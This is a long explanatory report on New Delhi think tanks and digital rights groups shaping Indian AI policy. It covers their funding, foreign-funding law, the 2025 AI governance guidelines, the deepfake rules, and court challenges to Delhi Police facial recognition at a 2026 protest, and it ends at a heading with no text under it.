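# Delhi's AI policy think tanks and digital rights groups

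## The six organisations, their funding and their methods

India has no statute on artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads AI policy and issued the non-binding India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. Several New Delhi organisations try to influence future policy, and six of them appear repeatedly in the debates. Carnegie India, the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) and the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy are think tanks. The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) and the Software Freedom Law Center, India (SFLC.in) are digital rights groups. The Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) is a research centre inside a law university. Some mostly help officials write rules and others mostly contest those rules, though a few have done both.

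### Who they are and who pays them

IFF began as SaveTheInternet.in, a volunteer campaign for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. According to Inc42's *Internet Freedom Foundation Seeks Donation To Grow Its Network Of Litigators*, the volunteers incorporated in 2016, with the lawyer Apar Gupta among the founders. An online encyclopedia entry, *Internet Freedom Foundation*, lists him as founder director. The group is a non-profit trust that files court petitions, runs campaigns and requests official records under the Right to Information (RTI) Act 2005. Its best-known AI work is Project Panoptic, which tracks facial recognition systems. In a 2022 entry for an arts prize, Ars Electronica's *Internet Freedom Foundation*, the group said it was funded domestically, mainly by small donations, and had more than 3,000 supporters.

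SFLC.in has a similar name to the Software Freedom Law Center in New York, a charity that gives free legal help to open-source developers, but the two are legally separate. The Software Freedom Law Center (2010) announced the Delhi office, led by the lawyer Mishi Choudhary, as an independent Indian society with start-up money from the New York centre's American donors and George Soros's Open Society Institute. SFLC.in's *Donors* page lists the New York centre, the World Wide Web Foundation and the Media Legal Defence Initiative. Besides software licensing, the Delhi group gives legal advice and policy analysis on privacy, free speech and platform rules.

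CCG, founded in 2013, is part of National Law University Delhi. Its executive director, Jhalak Kakkar, leads its research on AI governance and, according to Tech Policy Press' *Jhalak M. Kakkar*, sits on expert groups of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. CCG writes academic papers, comments on government drafts and supplies research to lawyers. In 2020 it sent comments to NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, on a working document about responsible AI. National Law University Delhi's *Centre for Communication Governance at NLU Delhi* names MeitY among the centre's funders, along with the MacArthur and Hewlett foundations, Omidyar Network and the United Nations Development Programme. The largest recent grant on record is from an American funder, the Ford Foundation, whose *National Law University, Delhi* lists $900,000 for the four years to August 2029.

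The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a not-for-profit company founded in 2013, drafts laws. By its own count, it has helped the government write 37 statutes and 40 sets of rules, compared with two pieces of litigation. Arghya Sengupta is founder and research director, and Shehnaz Ahmed leads the technology law team, which had eight members in the year to March 2026, according to Vidhi's *Impact Report 2025-26* (2026). Its funding comes largely from Indian philanthropy and business. Vidhi's *Patrons* page lists Tata Trusts, Azim Premji Philanthropic Initiatives, Bajaj Finserv and the technology lawyer Rahul Matthan, without amounts.

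Carnegie India, which opened in 2016, is the Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Its scholars write on technology and society, political economy and security, and it has hosted the Global Technology Summit with India's Ministry of External Affairs. In February 2026 the Endowment named Anit Mukherjee, a former army officer and scholar of civil-military relations, as director of Carnegie India from July.

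ORF is the oldest of the six, set up in 1990. Samir Saran is president. Two of its units deal with AI: the Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology, under Sameer Patil, and the Digital Societies Initiative, under Anirban Sarma. ORF publishes papers and commentary and runs the Raisina Dialogue, a foreign policy conference, with the Ministry of External Affairs.

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) discloses its income by donor. The entries in its *Domestic contributions received* for the financial year to March 2025 total about Rs 37 crore (a crore is ten million, so this is roughly $4.4 million). Reliance Industries, the conglomerate that owns the telecoms operator Jio and has its own AI business, gave Rs 22.5 crore of this as core funding, which is not tied to a project. The Indian arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco gave Rs 8.5 crore, and the Ministry of External Affairs gave about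 Rs 1.6 crore. ORF's *Foreign contributions received* lists another Rs 18.5 crore for the same year, from donors that include the Gates and MacArthur foundations and the US State Department.

Reliance supplied about two-fifths of the money on the two lists. Google, Microsoft and Facebook's Indian subsidiary together supplied about 3 per cent, or Rs 1.7 crore. American technology companies gave more in 2019-20, when the Facebook subsidiary alone gave Rs 3.3 crore. Foreign receipts rose to Rs 29.5 crore in the year to March 2026, and nearly two-thirds of that came from the Gates Foundation.

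### The law on foreign money

Under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act 2010 (FCRA), an Indian organisation may take money from abroad only if the Ministry of Home Affairs has registered it or given prior permission for a particular project. The government's explainer, the Press Information Bureau's *FCRA* (2026), sets out the conditions. An applicant for registration must have been active for three years. All the money must enter through one branch of the State Bank of India in New Delhi, and the recipient may spend no more than 20 per cent of it on administration. Registration lasts five years, and the government reviews the organisation before renewal. Since 2020 recipients have not been allowed to pass foreign money on to other associations. The government describes the law as a disclosure regime that does not interfere with genuine charity. The International Center for Not-for-Profit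 Law (ICNL), which monitors such laws worldwide, notes that organisations involved in political activity cannot receive foreign money at all and that decisions often take longer than the three months the law allows.

The law affects the six very unevenly. ORF receives grants from the American and British governments. SFLC.in has sought registration for several years and, according to its *Transparency* page, has been neither approved nor refused, although the ministry did permit some individual projects. It has given up its office and full-time staff and relies on volunteers. The ministry has given it no reason, so outsiders cannot tell whether its advocacy caused the delay. Registered groups can also lose access to foreign funds, as the Centre for Policy Research, another Delhi think tank, did when the ministry suspended its licence. This happened even though the centre counted the government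 among its funders, according to the Deccan Herald's *After FCRA licence suspension, think tank CPR claims Government of India is one of its donors*.

The rules on foreign funding tightened in 2026, and since 22 June a registration certificate has had to list an organisation's exact purposes and the states where it works. To renew, an organisation must show that it used at least Rs 10 lakh (Rs 1 million) of foreign money over the previous two years, which will be harder for small groups than for large ones. It must also identify the ultimate foreign donor when money comes through an intermediary.

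The government introduced a separate amendment bill on 25 March. It would let a designated authority take over an organisation's foreign-funded assets when its registration ends, and keep them if the organisation fails to regain its registration in time. The bill would also cut the maximum prison term for violations from five years to one. Opposition members objected that the authority could take the assets before any hearing. In August, Parliament sent the bill to a 31-member joint committee, which had not returned it by 6 December. The New Indian Express' *Lok Sabha will debate FCRA amendment Bill after JPC report* (2026) reports that the law minister said that day that the lower house would debate the bill after the committee finished its work.

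### Does the money shape the advice?

An organisation that depends on grants from companies or ministries has a reason to favour rules that suit its funders, and most companies would prefer light rules on AI. Among the six, the sharpest published version of this worry is about Vidhi and predates the AI debate. Vidhi helped the authority that runs Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, to draft the Aadhaar Act of 2016. Agarwal and Rautray (2018), in *From Net Neutrality to IBC & Aadhaar, How Vidhi Is Framing Key Government Legislation*, reported that the Supreme Court advocate Sanjay Hegde questioned whether Sengupta had a conflict of interest in arguing the government's position. Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies funds Vidhi, and Nilekani's husband, Nandan, was the Aadhaar authority's first chairman. The donor says it values Vidhi as a channel for "direct impact into policy making", which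 states its hopes openly but isn't evidence that a grant changed any clause.

On the accounts alone, ORF has the most to answer, since its largest donor has a commercial stake in how India regulates AI. Yet the accounts cannot settle the matter. A company may simply fund people who already agree with it, and the government has preferred light regulation for reasons of its own. The telling evidence would be a change in ORF's position after a change in its funding, or a paper that it dropped, and a list of receipts contains neither. CCG's record points the other way. It takes MeitY money, and it also assisted in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, the 2015 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a criminal provision of the Information Technology Act, MeitY's main statute. (CCG does not date the ministry's grants, so the two may never have overlapped.)

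The groups answer the charge in different ways. ORF presents its work as non-partisan and independent. Carnegie India takes no institutional positions on policy, according to a standing notice in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Anit Mukherjee Joins Carnegie India as Director* (2026). This leaves each view to its author but does not address which subjects attract grants. Bahram Vakil, a corporate lawyer on Vidhi's board who had attended one board meeting at the time, attributes Vidhi's standing with government to the quality of its work and to its having "no axe to grind". SFLC.in says that it aligns with no interest group, and points out that critics have accused it both of hostility to multinationals over software patents and of siding with platforms over free speech.

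Foreign funding also attracts suspicion in Delhi. In Agarwal and Rautray's feature, the internet policy researcher Sunil Abraham said that Vidhi's lack of foreign funding gave it credibility with the government. This suspicion and the FCRA push Indian groups towards domestic donors, who in practice are either thousands of small contributors, as at IFF, or people with Indian business fortunes.

Staff also move between organisations in this small field. Rudra Chaudhuri led Carnegie India from 2018, and the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) now lists him as a vice president. S. Paul Kapur is on leave from ORF to serve as the US assistant secretary of state for South and Central Asia. Lalit Panda worked at the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, before joining Vidhi, where he helped draft the first version of India's data protection law. Lakra, a technology fellow at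 Vidhi, previously worked at IT for Change, a digital rights organisation, and Ikigai Law, a technology law firm (author note, Lakra 2025). So when two of these institutions agree, they may be drawing on the same few people.

### Where outsiders can act

Consultation is the most open route. MeitY publishes a draft, sets a deadline and takes written comments from anyone. But Indian law does not require ministries to invite comments on draft legislation, as ICNL explains, and practice varies. The government passed the 2020 amendments to the FCRA without public consultation.

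Credit is hard to assign even when a consultation succeeds. In 2016 the telecoms regulator barred operators from charging different prices for different online content, which ended Facebook's Free Basics scheme in India. Tactical Tech's *Internet Freedom Foundation* (2023) credits the campaign that gathered over 1.2 million signatures and later became IFF. CCG says the regulator adopted language from its submission. SFLC.in lists resistance to Free Basics among its causes, and Agarwal and Rautray's feature counted the pricing norms as part of Vidhi's drafting work. All four accounts could be true, but none shows what the regulator would have done without the group it credits.

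Expert committees are open to fewer people, because the government picks their members and who assists them. Vidhi supported the committee under Justice B.N. Srikrishna that produced a data protection bill in 2018. The official Ajay Bhushan Pandey later credited Vidhi's research with letting the committee finish quickly. The government withdrew the successor to that bill in 2022 and passed a different law a year later, so assisting the committee did not guarantee the outcome. Parliament's committees also take evidence, some of it unsolicited. Vidhi traces its origin to an unsolicited report on the nuclear liability bill that a group of graduate students sent to a standing committee in 2009-10. According to Sengupta, many of the suggestions became law.

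An applicant can file an RTI request without being invited to, by writing to the information officer of a public authority and paying a small fee. The officer should answer within 30 days. The applicant can appeal a refusal to a senior officer in the same authority and then to an information commission. RTI requests can uncover tenders, contracts and internal policies that no ministry has published, and these records may later be used as evidence in court.

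The last route is through the courts. Article 226 of the Constitution lets a petitioner ask a High Court to enforce fundamental rights, and Article 32 lets them go straight to the Supreme Court. In public interest litigation, judges relax the usual rule that only the injured person may sue, so an organisation can petition on behalf of people who cannot. The Delhi High Court is the natural forum for many challenges to central ministries and the Delhi Police. The court first decides whether to issue notice, which obliges the government to respond. It may suspend the challenged measure in the meantime, but often does not, and a final ruling can take years. A group can also join someone else's case as an intervener or, as CCG has done, give research to the lawyers.

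### Privacy, data protection and the right to information

Most challenges to state use of AI rest on *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), in which nine judges of the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Constitution protects privacy as a fundamental right. Under the Puttaswamy test, a state intrusion on privacy needs a law that authorises it, a legitimate aim, and means proportionate to that aim. Petitioners can invoke the first requirement wherever an agency has bought a surveillance system without a statute authorising it. But in 2018 a majority of the court applied the test to the Aadhaar Act and upheld most of the scheme.

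The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (DPDP Act) offers limited protection against the state because it gives the state wide exemptions. Section 17 lets the central government exempt any state agency from the whole Act by notification, on grounds such as national security and public order. Anyone who processes personal data to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence, including a police force, is also exempt from most of the Act's duties, such as those on consent and erasure, without any notification. They must still keep the data secure. Neither exemption displaces the Puttaswamy test, because Parliament cannot waive a constitutional right by statute, so litigants keep returning to the 2017 judgment.

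The same Act narrowed the RTI Act. Previously an officer could withhold personal information only if it had no relationship to public activity or if disclosure would unjustifiably invade someone's privacy, and a larger public interest could override the refusal. Section 44(3) of the DPDP Act, in force since November 2025, replaced this with a flat exemption for personal information. A general clause still allows an authority to disclose any exempt record when the public interest outweighs the harm, but the applicant now has to persuade the authority. Officials can now much more easily refuse to name who approved the purchase of a facial recognition system, though its price and error rate are not personal information and should remain open to requests.

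The Digital News Publishers Association challenged the DPDP Act in the Supreme Court on 6 October 2026, objecting that the Act contains no exemption for journalism. Three weeks later the court issued notice on the association's request for interim relief, but it declined to suspend the provisions before hearing the government.

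## Advice and objections on AI regulation

In March 2024 MeitY issued an advisory that told companies to get the government's permission before deploying certain AI models in India. It also told them to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the spread of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. The advisory took effect immediately and drew sharp criticism. The ministry soon replaced it with one that dropped the permission requirement. Mohanty and Sahu (2024), in *India’s Advance on AI Regulation*, report that an official blamed the original advisory on another agency's influence, but they do not say whose criticism led the ministry to replace it. Much of the technology industry was alarmed, so no Delhi group can take sole credit for the reversal.

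### Carnegie India's case for waiting

Amlan Mohanty and Shatakratu Sahu published their Carnegie India study in November 2024, when MeitY had no settled position. They held discussions over several months and interviewed 17 senior officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars, all anonymously, but do not say how many came from each group.

Officials disagreed. MeitY favoured light-touch regulation, but one official working on AI policy said the ministry was "not doing enough" about the risks. None of the industry representatives wanted a standalone AI law, though companies generally accepted extra rules for high-risk uses. Most people from civil society also opposed a comprehensive law for now, but they doubted that existing laws could handle the new risks and wanted regulators to step in where AI could cause irreversible harm. One activist singled out the government's own use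 of AI and called for a review of procurement rules and facial recognition. Lawyers were split, with one camp wanting a separate law.

The paper therefore concluded that binding rules would be premature. India had no comprehensive assessment of AI risks and no evidence of market failure that would justify the cost of compliance. Existing laws covered many harms, and self-regulation might deal with others more cheaply. The paper recommended self-regulation for at least the next six to twelve months.

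Their roadmap has seven steps. The government would study AI's risks and benefits, classify the risks by evidence of harm, and look for gaps in existing law. Companies would meanwhile adopt voluntary commitments on testing, misinformation, privacy and security. New legal provisions would let the government create rights or impose duties if evidence of market failure emerged. Sectoral regulators would take the lead in their own fields, and the Prime Minister's Office or the National Security Council Secretariat would coordinate them. The government would also consult a wider range of experts.

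Mohanty and Sahu's case is weakest on evidence. They acknowledge that India had no credible risk classification based on observed harm. If nobody is collecting reports of harm systematically, a lack of evidence is a poor guide to how much harm there is. Their roadmap partly addresses this by putting evidence-gathering first. Interviewees also said that poor expertise, weak investigative powers and inconsistent enforcement would stop the government from implementing new AI rules, but the same problems would hamper the existing laws that Mohanty and Sahu rely on.

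The roadmap also departs from the views of many of the experts, who said India urgently needed co-regulation, in which the state develops or endorses standards that industry then applies. The roadmap rejected co-regulation until it had worked in another field, and noted that the government had turned down several such proposals from the online gaming industry.

### The January 2025 draft

MeitY published a draft report on AI governance on 6 January 2025. According to the Centre for Internet & Society, a research organisation outside the six, the ministry had set up the drafting subcommittee in November 2023. The draft proposed a permanent committee to coordinate ministries and promote self-regulation. The proposal looks much like Carnegie India's advice, but Mohanty and Sahu noted that the subcommittee had already prepared a draft when their study came out. The study therefore can't have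 set the draft's original direction, though they may have influenced officials in conversation.

MeitY first allowed 20 days for comments. The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF, 2025) objected that this was too short, and that an English document with an online form would exclude many of the people whom AI affects. It asked for public hearings, several languages and the publication of all submissions. MeitY extended the deadline to 27 February after requests from stakeholders, according to Adgully's *MeitY extends deadline for AI governance guidelines feedback*. IFF attributes this small gain to its own urging and that of other civil society groups, which is plausible.

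IFF wanted binding rules that varied with risk, as in the European Union's AI Act. Systems used in policing or welfare would face stricter duties than simple chatbots. The law would require outside audits and assessments of an algorithm's likely effects, and would address "proxy discrimination", in which a system treats people differently based on data that stand in for caste or religion. IFF also asked for protection for gig workers, whose tasks and pay often depend on algorithms they cannot inspect. SFLC.in also sent recommendations and welcomed the government's decision to invite comments.

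MeitY received more than 2,500 submissions. In July 2025 it appointed a second committee to review them and write the final text.

### What the Guidelines recommend

The second committee, under Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, produced the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which MeitY released on 5 November 2025. The committee adapted its seven principles, or sutras, from an August 2025 report for the Reserve Bank of India. The most disputed, "innovation over restraint", holds that responsible innovation should take priority over caution, other things being equal.

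The committee decided that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". Regulators would apply existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer rights and crime, and the government would amend them where it found gaps. One gap is in the Information Technology Act, which protects intermediaries from liability for other people's content if they do not select or modify it. A chatbot generates its own text, so the committee doubted that this protection would cover it and recommended an amendment to settle who is liable.

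For most other risks, the committee preferred voluntary measures. Companies would publish transparency reports, certify their own compliance and submit to scrutiny from competitors and the public. In return, they might get technical help, official endorsement or access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test products with some legal immunity. Some measures could become mandatory as the industry matures. The committee also proposed a national database to which companies could report AI incidents without fear of penalties. The database would supply the evidence that Mohanty and Sahu found missing, but under the action plan it would not be working until the medium term.

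The techno-legal approach would build some legal requirements into the technology itself. The committee's main example is a system of digital consent tokens that India developed for sharing financial data. An adapted version would let developers train models on personal data only through channels that enforce and record permission. The committee admitted that such tools can reduce a model's performance and do little about its effects after training.

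A proposed AI Governance Group under the government's Principal Scientific Adviser would coordinate ministries and regulators, with advice from a Technology and Policy Expert Committee. The AI Safety Institute would carry out technical work, and existing regulators would remain responsible for enforcement.

### Who wrote them

None of the 11 people on the committee's own list appears under the name of any of the six organisations, and no digital rights group had a seat. Mohanty is listed as a non-resident fellow of NITI Aayog, and Carnegie India now describes him as a former fellow. The other members include five officials from MeitY, its IndiaAI programme and the telecoms department, as well as Rahul Matthan, the lawyer who donates to Vidhi, and Sharad Sharma of iSPIRT, a group that promotes digital public infrastructure. The Guidelines list Kalika Bali as an adviser to IndiaAI, while the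 government's announcement, the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), describes Bali as senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research India.

The committee cited four Carnegie India publications, including the 2024 study as a source for its risk categories. Five of the six categories closely follow the study's five, and the sixth is national security. An annex that matches AI harms with existing Indian laws repeats all six rows of a table in the study, in nearly the same words, and adds one on securities trading. The annex also repeats the study's mistake of calling the Protection of Children from Sexual Offences Act the "Prevention of Children from Sexual Offences Act". The committee twice cited a 2025 paper on self-regulation that Mohanty wrote for the Centre for Responsible AI at Ravindran's institute.

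A Carnegie India study supplied part of the Guidelines, and one of its authors helped to draft them, but it is much harder to show that the study changed the policy. MeitY already preferred a light touch in 2024, and three members of the drafting committee had worked on the January draft. The committee also did not follow some of Carnegie India's advice. Mohanty and Sahu wanted legal provisions that would let the government act quickly against market failures, but the committee left new laws to the long term in its action plan. They had also suggested either a new regulator or more resources for MeitY to enforce the rules, but the committee proposed no new regulator.

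There is less evidence that the other think tanks influenced the committee. The committee cited CCG's 2022 report on intermediary liability when discussing how broadly Indian law defines an intermediary. It also cited ORF fellow Anulekha Nandi's brief on Indian AI governance, which an American research institute had published. These citations do not mean that CCG or ORF supported the committee's conclusions. The reference list contains nothing from Vidhi, IFF or SFLC.in.

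### The Internet Freedom Foundation's objections

IFF published its critique later in November 2025, and The Wire also ran it as *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*. IFF argued that "innovation over restraint" makes deployment the default whenever regulators are unsure. People who depend on the state for food rations or other essential services could then become test subjects for risky systems.

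IFF's main complaint was that the committee used the language of ethics instead of grounding AI policy in the constitutional rights to equality, free expression and personal liberty. People can go to court over a violation of a constitutional right but may have no remedy for a lapse in "responsible innovation". IFF also found no binding duties for high-risk uses and no special duties for the state. It said such duties might include public registers of the algorithms used in welfare and policing, a right to a human alternative for essential services, and an ombudsman or tribunal for algorithmic harms. It also objected that none of the proposed oversight bodies would have independence guaranteed by statute or clear powers to stop a harmful deployment.

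The text supports much of this criticism. The committee discussed the police mainly as investigators of AI-enabled crime who need training, and said little about police use of AI. The list of experts for the advisory committee covers engineering, law, public administration and national security, but has no reserved place for civil society or affected communities.

Other parts of IFF's criticism go too far. The innovation principle applies only "other things being equal", so on its face it settles only close cases, although a regulator who wanted to avoid acting could treat many cases as close. IFF also described all the new bodies as under MeitY's administration, but the Principal Scientific Adviser would chair the proposed AI Governance Group, which would include other ministries and several regulators. The group would still be part of the government, so IFF's point about independence still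 holds.

Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, has denied that the Guidelines allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems and said that they take a proportionate, risk-based approach, according to a news agency page titled *India AI Governance Guidelines*. But the Guidelines are not binding. Matthan (2025), in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation*, explained that the text contains the committee's recommendations and that the government must decide what to do with them. Any restriction has to come from other laws, which IFF says do too little, especially when the state is the user.

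IFF and Carnegie India disagree about who should bear the risk when the evidence is uncertain. Mohanty and Sahu would wait for evidence before imposing duties on companies, because unnecessary rules could slow a useful technology. IFF would impose duties first where a mistake could deprive someone of their liberty or food. Both positions are reasonable for some systems. The case for waiting is weakest for policing and welfare, where people cannot switch to a competitor and market failure is a poor measure of harm. IFF acknowledged that it had not worked out what its preferred statute should look like.

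In *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing*, Sinha wrote that the Guidelines "do not achieve much" apart from letting the government tick a box before its February 2026 summit.

IFF did see some improvement on the January draft. The proposed institutions were more concrete, and the committee had moved away from fingerprinting AI-made content with identity markers. That change is consistent with IFF's earlier warning about the surveillance risks of tracing people through technical systems. However, the committee did not explain which of the 2,500 submissions led to which changes, and MeitY did not act on IFF's request to publish them all, which makes it harder to tell whose advice influenced the committee.

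### How the rules on synthetic content changed

The committee favoured voluntary measures for AI in general, but MeitY was already writing binding rules for deepfakes. In October 2025 it published a draft amendment to the IT Rules, which set out what intermediaries must do to keep their protection from liability. The draft created a legal category called synthetically generated information. Services that help users make such content would have to label it, and large social media platforms would have to ask users whether their uploads were synthetic and check the answers. The final rules kept this structure but changed several important details.

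| | October 2025 draft | February 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as synthetic | Any information created or altered by computer that reasonably appears authentic | Audio, images and video that seem real and show people or events in a way that viewers could mistake for the real thing |
| Exclusions | None listed | Routine good-faith editing, ordinary documents and teaching materials, and accessibility improvements |
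| Label | At least 10 per cent of the visible area, or the first 10 per cent of an audio clip | A prominent label, with no fixed size |
| Time to remove unlawful content after an official order | No change to the existing 36 hours | Three hours |

Under the draft definition, someone who corrected the colours in a photograph might have had to add a label covering a tenth of the image, a problem the final version avoids.

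Critics had asked for changes of this kind. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, objected in November 2025 to a simple division between "AI" and "not AI", and endorsed IFF's concerns about the draft. Technology companies also opposed the fixed label size. Since companies and rights groups wanted some of the same changes, the final text shows that MeitY accepted the objections, but not whose objections mattered. The companies had more leverage because they would have to build the labelling systems.

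However, the ministry made the removal rules stricter by adding a three-hour deadline that was not in the October draft, so nobody could object to it during that consultation. The deadline applies to unlawful content generally, not only to deepfakes. Three hours gives a platform little time to question an order, so the safest course is to remove the material. The rules took effect on 20 February 2026.

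Five weeks later, on 30 March, MeitY proposed further amendments. SFLC.in asked the ministry to withdraw them entirely, according to CIO&Leader's *SFLC.in Urges MeitY to Withdraw Draft IT Rules Amendments*. Tech Observer reports that SFLC.in argued that platforms would remove lawful posts in advance to protect themselves, that the rules would extend official oversight to ordinary social media users, and that they could conflict with the DPDP Act. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* quotes SFLC.in's warning of "unprecedented amounts of digital censorship". There are no removal figures under the new proposals to test this forecast, but it is plausible because the three-hour deadline already gives platforms a reason to remove too much.

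IFF also demanded withdrawal. In a statement that NewsClick published, it accused MeitY of "digital authoritarianism" and said the government should pursue its aims through legislation in Parliament, not through rules that go beyond their parent statute. The Editors Guild of India and the DIGIPUB News India Foundation, associations of journalists and news publishers, joined the opposition. MeitY then held a consultation that IFF attended. According to The Federal, IFF said afterwards that the ministry's secretary had indicated some modifications. Raman Jit Singh Chima of Access Now, an international digital rights group, also attended but was more cautious, saying real commitment would mean incorporating the feedback.

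### The turn towards a law

By October 2026 the government had changed its mind about legislation. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month as the basis for a techno-legal framework for regulating AI, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). He wanted the paper to focus on safety and deepfakes, and said industry would have to take primary responsibility for AI's risks, as IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports. On 23 October he went further and said the risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

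This plan is closer to what IFF had asked for than anything in the Guidelines, but Vaishnaw justified it by the risk from AI itself. The plan also doesn't refute Carnegie India's study, which opposed a comprehensive law only "for now" and expected the government to need new powers eventually. The two sides would probably still disagree about what the law should contain. A law on model safety and deepfakes could bind companies but not police or welfare agencies, giving IFF a statute without the duties on the state that it considers most urgent.

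MeitY did not publish its consultation paper in the promised month. On 6 December it attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The six organisations have no proposed text to support or oppose until the ministry publishes the paper.

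## Challenges to police facial recognition

Facial recognition software turns a face into a numerical template and compares it with templates in a database. Delhi Police acquired such software in 2018 to trace missing children. By 2026 they were using it on a student protest, and two politicians had taken them to court. None of the six organisations brought either case, but IFF had spent years collecting the kind of evidence such cases need.

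### How IFF builds a challenge

IFF usually starts with a government tender or a news report, which may be the first public sign that an agency has bought a system. It then files RTI requests to find out what the system is for, which database it searches and what law authorises it. It publishes the answers and sends the agency a legal notice, a formal letter that explains why the system is unlawful and demands that the agency stop. If the agency carries on, IFF can support a court case or supply the evidence for one.

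Project Panoptic, which the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) launched in 2020, puts much of this work on a public website. Volunteers from the technology groups DataKind and Frappe helped build it, according to IFF's *About the Project*. At the time, the National Crime Records Bureau, the Home Ministry agency that keeps national police databases, was preparing a tender for a nationwide facial recognition system. Biometric Update's *‘Project Panoptic’ launches as facial recognition use by Delhi Police expands* put the proposed price at Rs 308 crore, or about $42 million.

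A 2017 petition in the Delhi High Court asked the authorities to find missing children and reunite them with their families, and the police turned to facial recognition to help. The system worked badly, and at least three court orders recorded the judges' dissatisfaction with it, the last in August 2019, according to the Internet Freedom Foundation's *The Delhi Police must stop it's facial recognition system*. The foundation also found no clear direction from the court to use the software, even for missing children.

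The Indian Express then reported that the police were using the software on crowds at public gatherings. One was a rally by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to Inc42's *IFF Sends Legal Notice To Govt For Surveillance Using Facial Recognition*. Within about a day of the report, IFF sent a legal notice to the Home Ministry and the police commissioner demanding that they halt and recall the system, but the police kept it.

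RTI requests have revealed some details of how the police use facial recognition. When one applicant asked whether they had used it to investigate 750 cases from the 2020 riots in north-east Delhi, the police refused to answer, citing an exemption for intellectual property. Biometric Update reports that the Chief Information Commissioner warned them to handle future requests more carefully. In response to other requests, the police disclosed in July 2022 that they generally used the system only for missing persons, serious crimes and unidentified bodies, and that they treated a similarity score of 80 per cent or more as a match. IFF says other replies show that the police introduced facial recognition without a privacy impact assessment, a study of the data a system will collect and the harm it could do.

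### Delhi's cameras and databases

In February 2026 the Home Minister, Amit Shah, opened a command centre at Delhi Police headquarters that receives live video from across the city. The News Minute's *Explained* cites IFF's estimate that the network links about 25,000 cameras, including Delhi Metro and railway cameras. That figure may include cameras not yet working. The police had linked more than 15,000 older cameras and planned to add 10,000 in the first phase, but only 2,100 AI-enabled cameras were operating when the centre opened. The software can detect faces, read number plates, recognise hand gestures and estimate crowd density.

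Reports of the facial recognition database's size differ widely. In 2025 a senior officer described a list of more than 20,000 known criminals, while reports on Independence Day security that year gave about 300,000 records. A later trade report put the total at about 350,000. These numbers may refer to different lists or dates, but the police have not explained the differences.

In 2019 the Indian Express found that the police searched three sets of images. One held more than 150,000 "history-sheeters", people on whom the police keep a file because of their record, and another held 2,000 terrorism suspects. The police had compiled the third, of "rabble-rousers and miscreants", from footage of protests, so at least in 2019 a person could enter a police database by attending a demonstration.

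The police rely on an internal order of 9 June 2022, whose scope is disputed. The Home Ministry told Parliament in 2025 that the order allows facial recognition to identify "suspected individuals or known criminals". BOOM's *Smile, You're At A Protest* (2026) says the order covers only tracing missing children, identifying unclaimed bodies and investigating serious crime. BOOM's account matches the police's RTI reply a month after the order. On either account, the order is an executive instruction, not a statute, so it is a weak basis for meeting the Puttaswamy test's requirement of a law.

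### Surveillance at Jantar Mantar

On 20 June 2026 the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP) and several student groups began a sit-in at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's main protest site. They were protesting against the leak of exam papers for NEET, the national entrance test for medical schools, and wanted the education minister to resign. According to an estimate in Rahim's petition, more than 10,000 people attended at the peak. A march to Parliament on 20 July ended in clashes with the police. The organisers called off the protest on 25 July, after the minister stepped down.

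Police there used a vehicle called Ikshana, which carried eight cameras on a mast and ran facial recognition on live video. A second vehicle, DP-Drishti, drew on nearby CCTV cameras and displayed a confidence score for each match. Aditya Infotech built both under its CP PLUS brand. Officers also wore AjnaLens smart glasses, made by the Mumbai company Dimension NXG, which can check faces against more than 10,000 profiles on an officer's phone without a network connection. They used a mobile app called Abhigyan to fingerprint protesters they had not arrested and search a national database.

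Protesters said officers also filmed them while they ate, rested and sought medical help. Women said officers filmed them at close range when their clothes were soaked with rain. Some students said officers threatened to send their pictures to their parents and universities. The police denied carrying out intrusive surveillance.

The Internet Freedom Foundation wrote to the police commissioner to demand that the police stop processing protesters' biometric data and delete what they had collected. The police instead defended the system in court.

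### Aishe Ghosh's petition

Aishe Ghosh, a former president of the Jawaharlal Nehru University students' union and a leader of the Communist Party of India (Marxist), took a public interest petition to the Delhi High Court on 15 July. The petition focused on the continuous filming and the threats.

Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, appearing for the police, told the court that there was "no snooping", that the police routinely record protests to keep order, and that protesters post their own videos anyway. Pahwa's *Protest Surveillance* and several news outlets noted that he also called the case "luxury litigation". The central government added that it was ironic to claim privacy at a public protest site, according to Jha's *Right to privacy claims at protest site ironic*.

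These arguments have some force against a complaint about filming, because people at a public demonstration expect cameras, but they do little to answer the concern about facial recognition. A bystander's video shows that someone attended, but a match with a police record attaches a name and a case history to the face. Calling a case a luxury also does not explain what law authorises the conduct.

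The judges asked whether the police had a standard procedure for protest sites. On 27 July they postponed the case for a day, as *'Let Things Cool Down Further'* (Thapliyal, 2026) reported. The next day, according to *Jantar Mantar Protests* (Prasad, 2026), they suggested that Ghosh file a fresh petition after studying the police procedures and the data protection law. By then the protest was over, and the suggestion gave the protesters no immediate protection.

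### A. A. Rahim's petition

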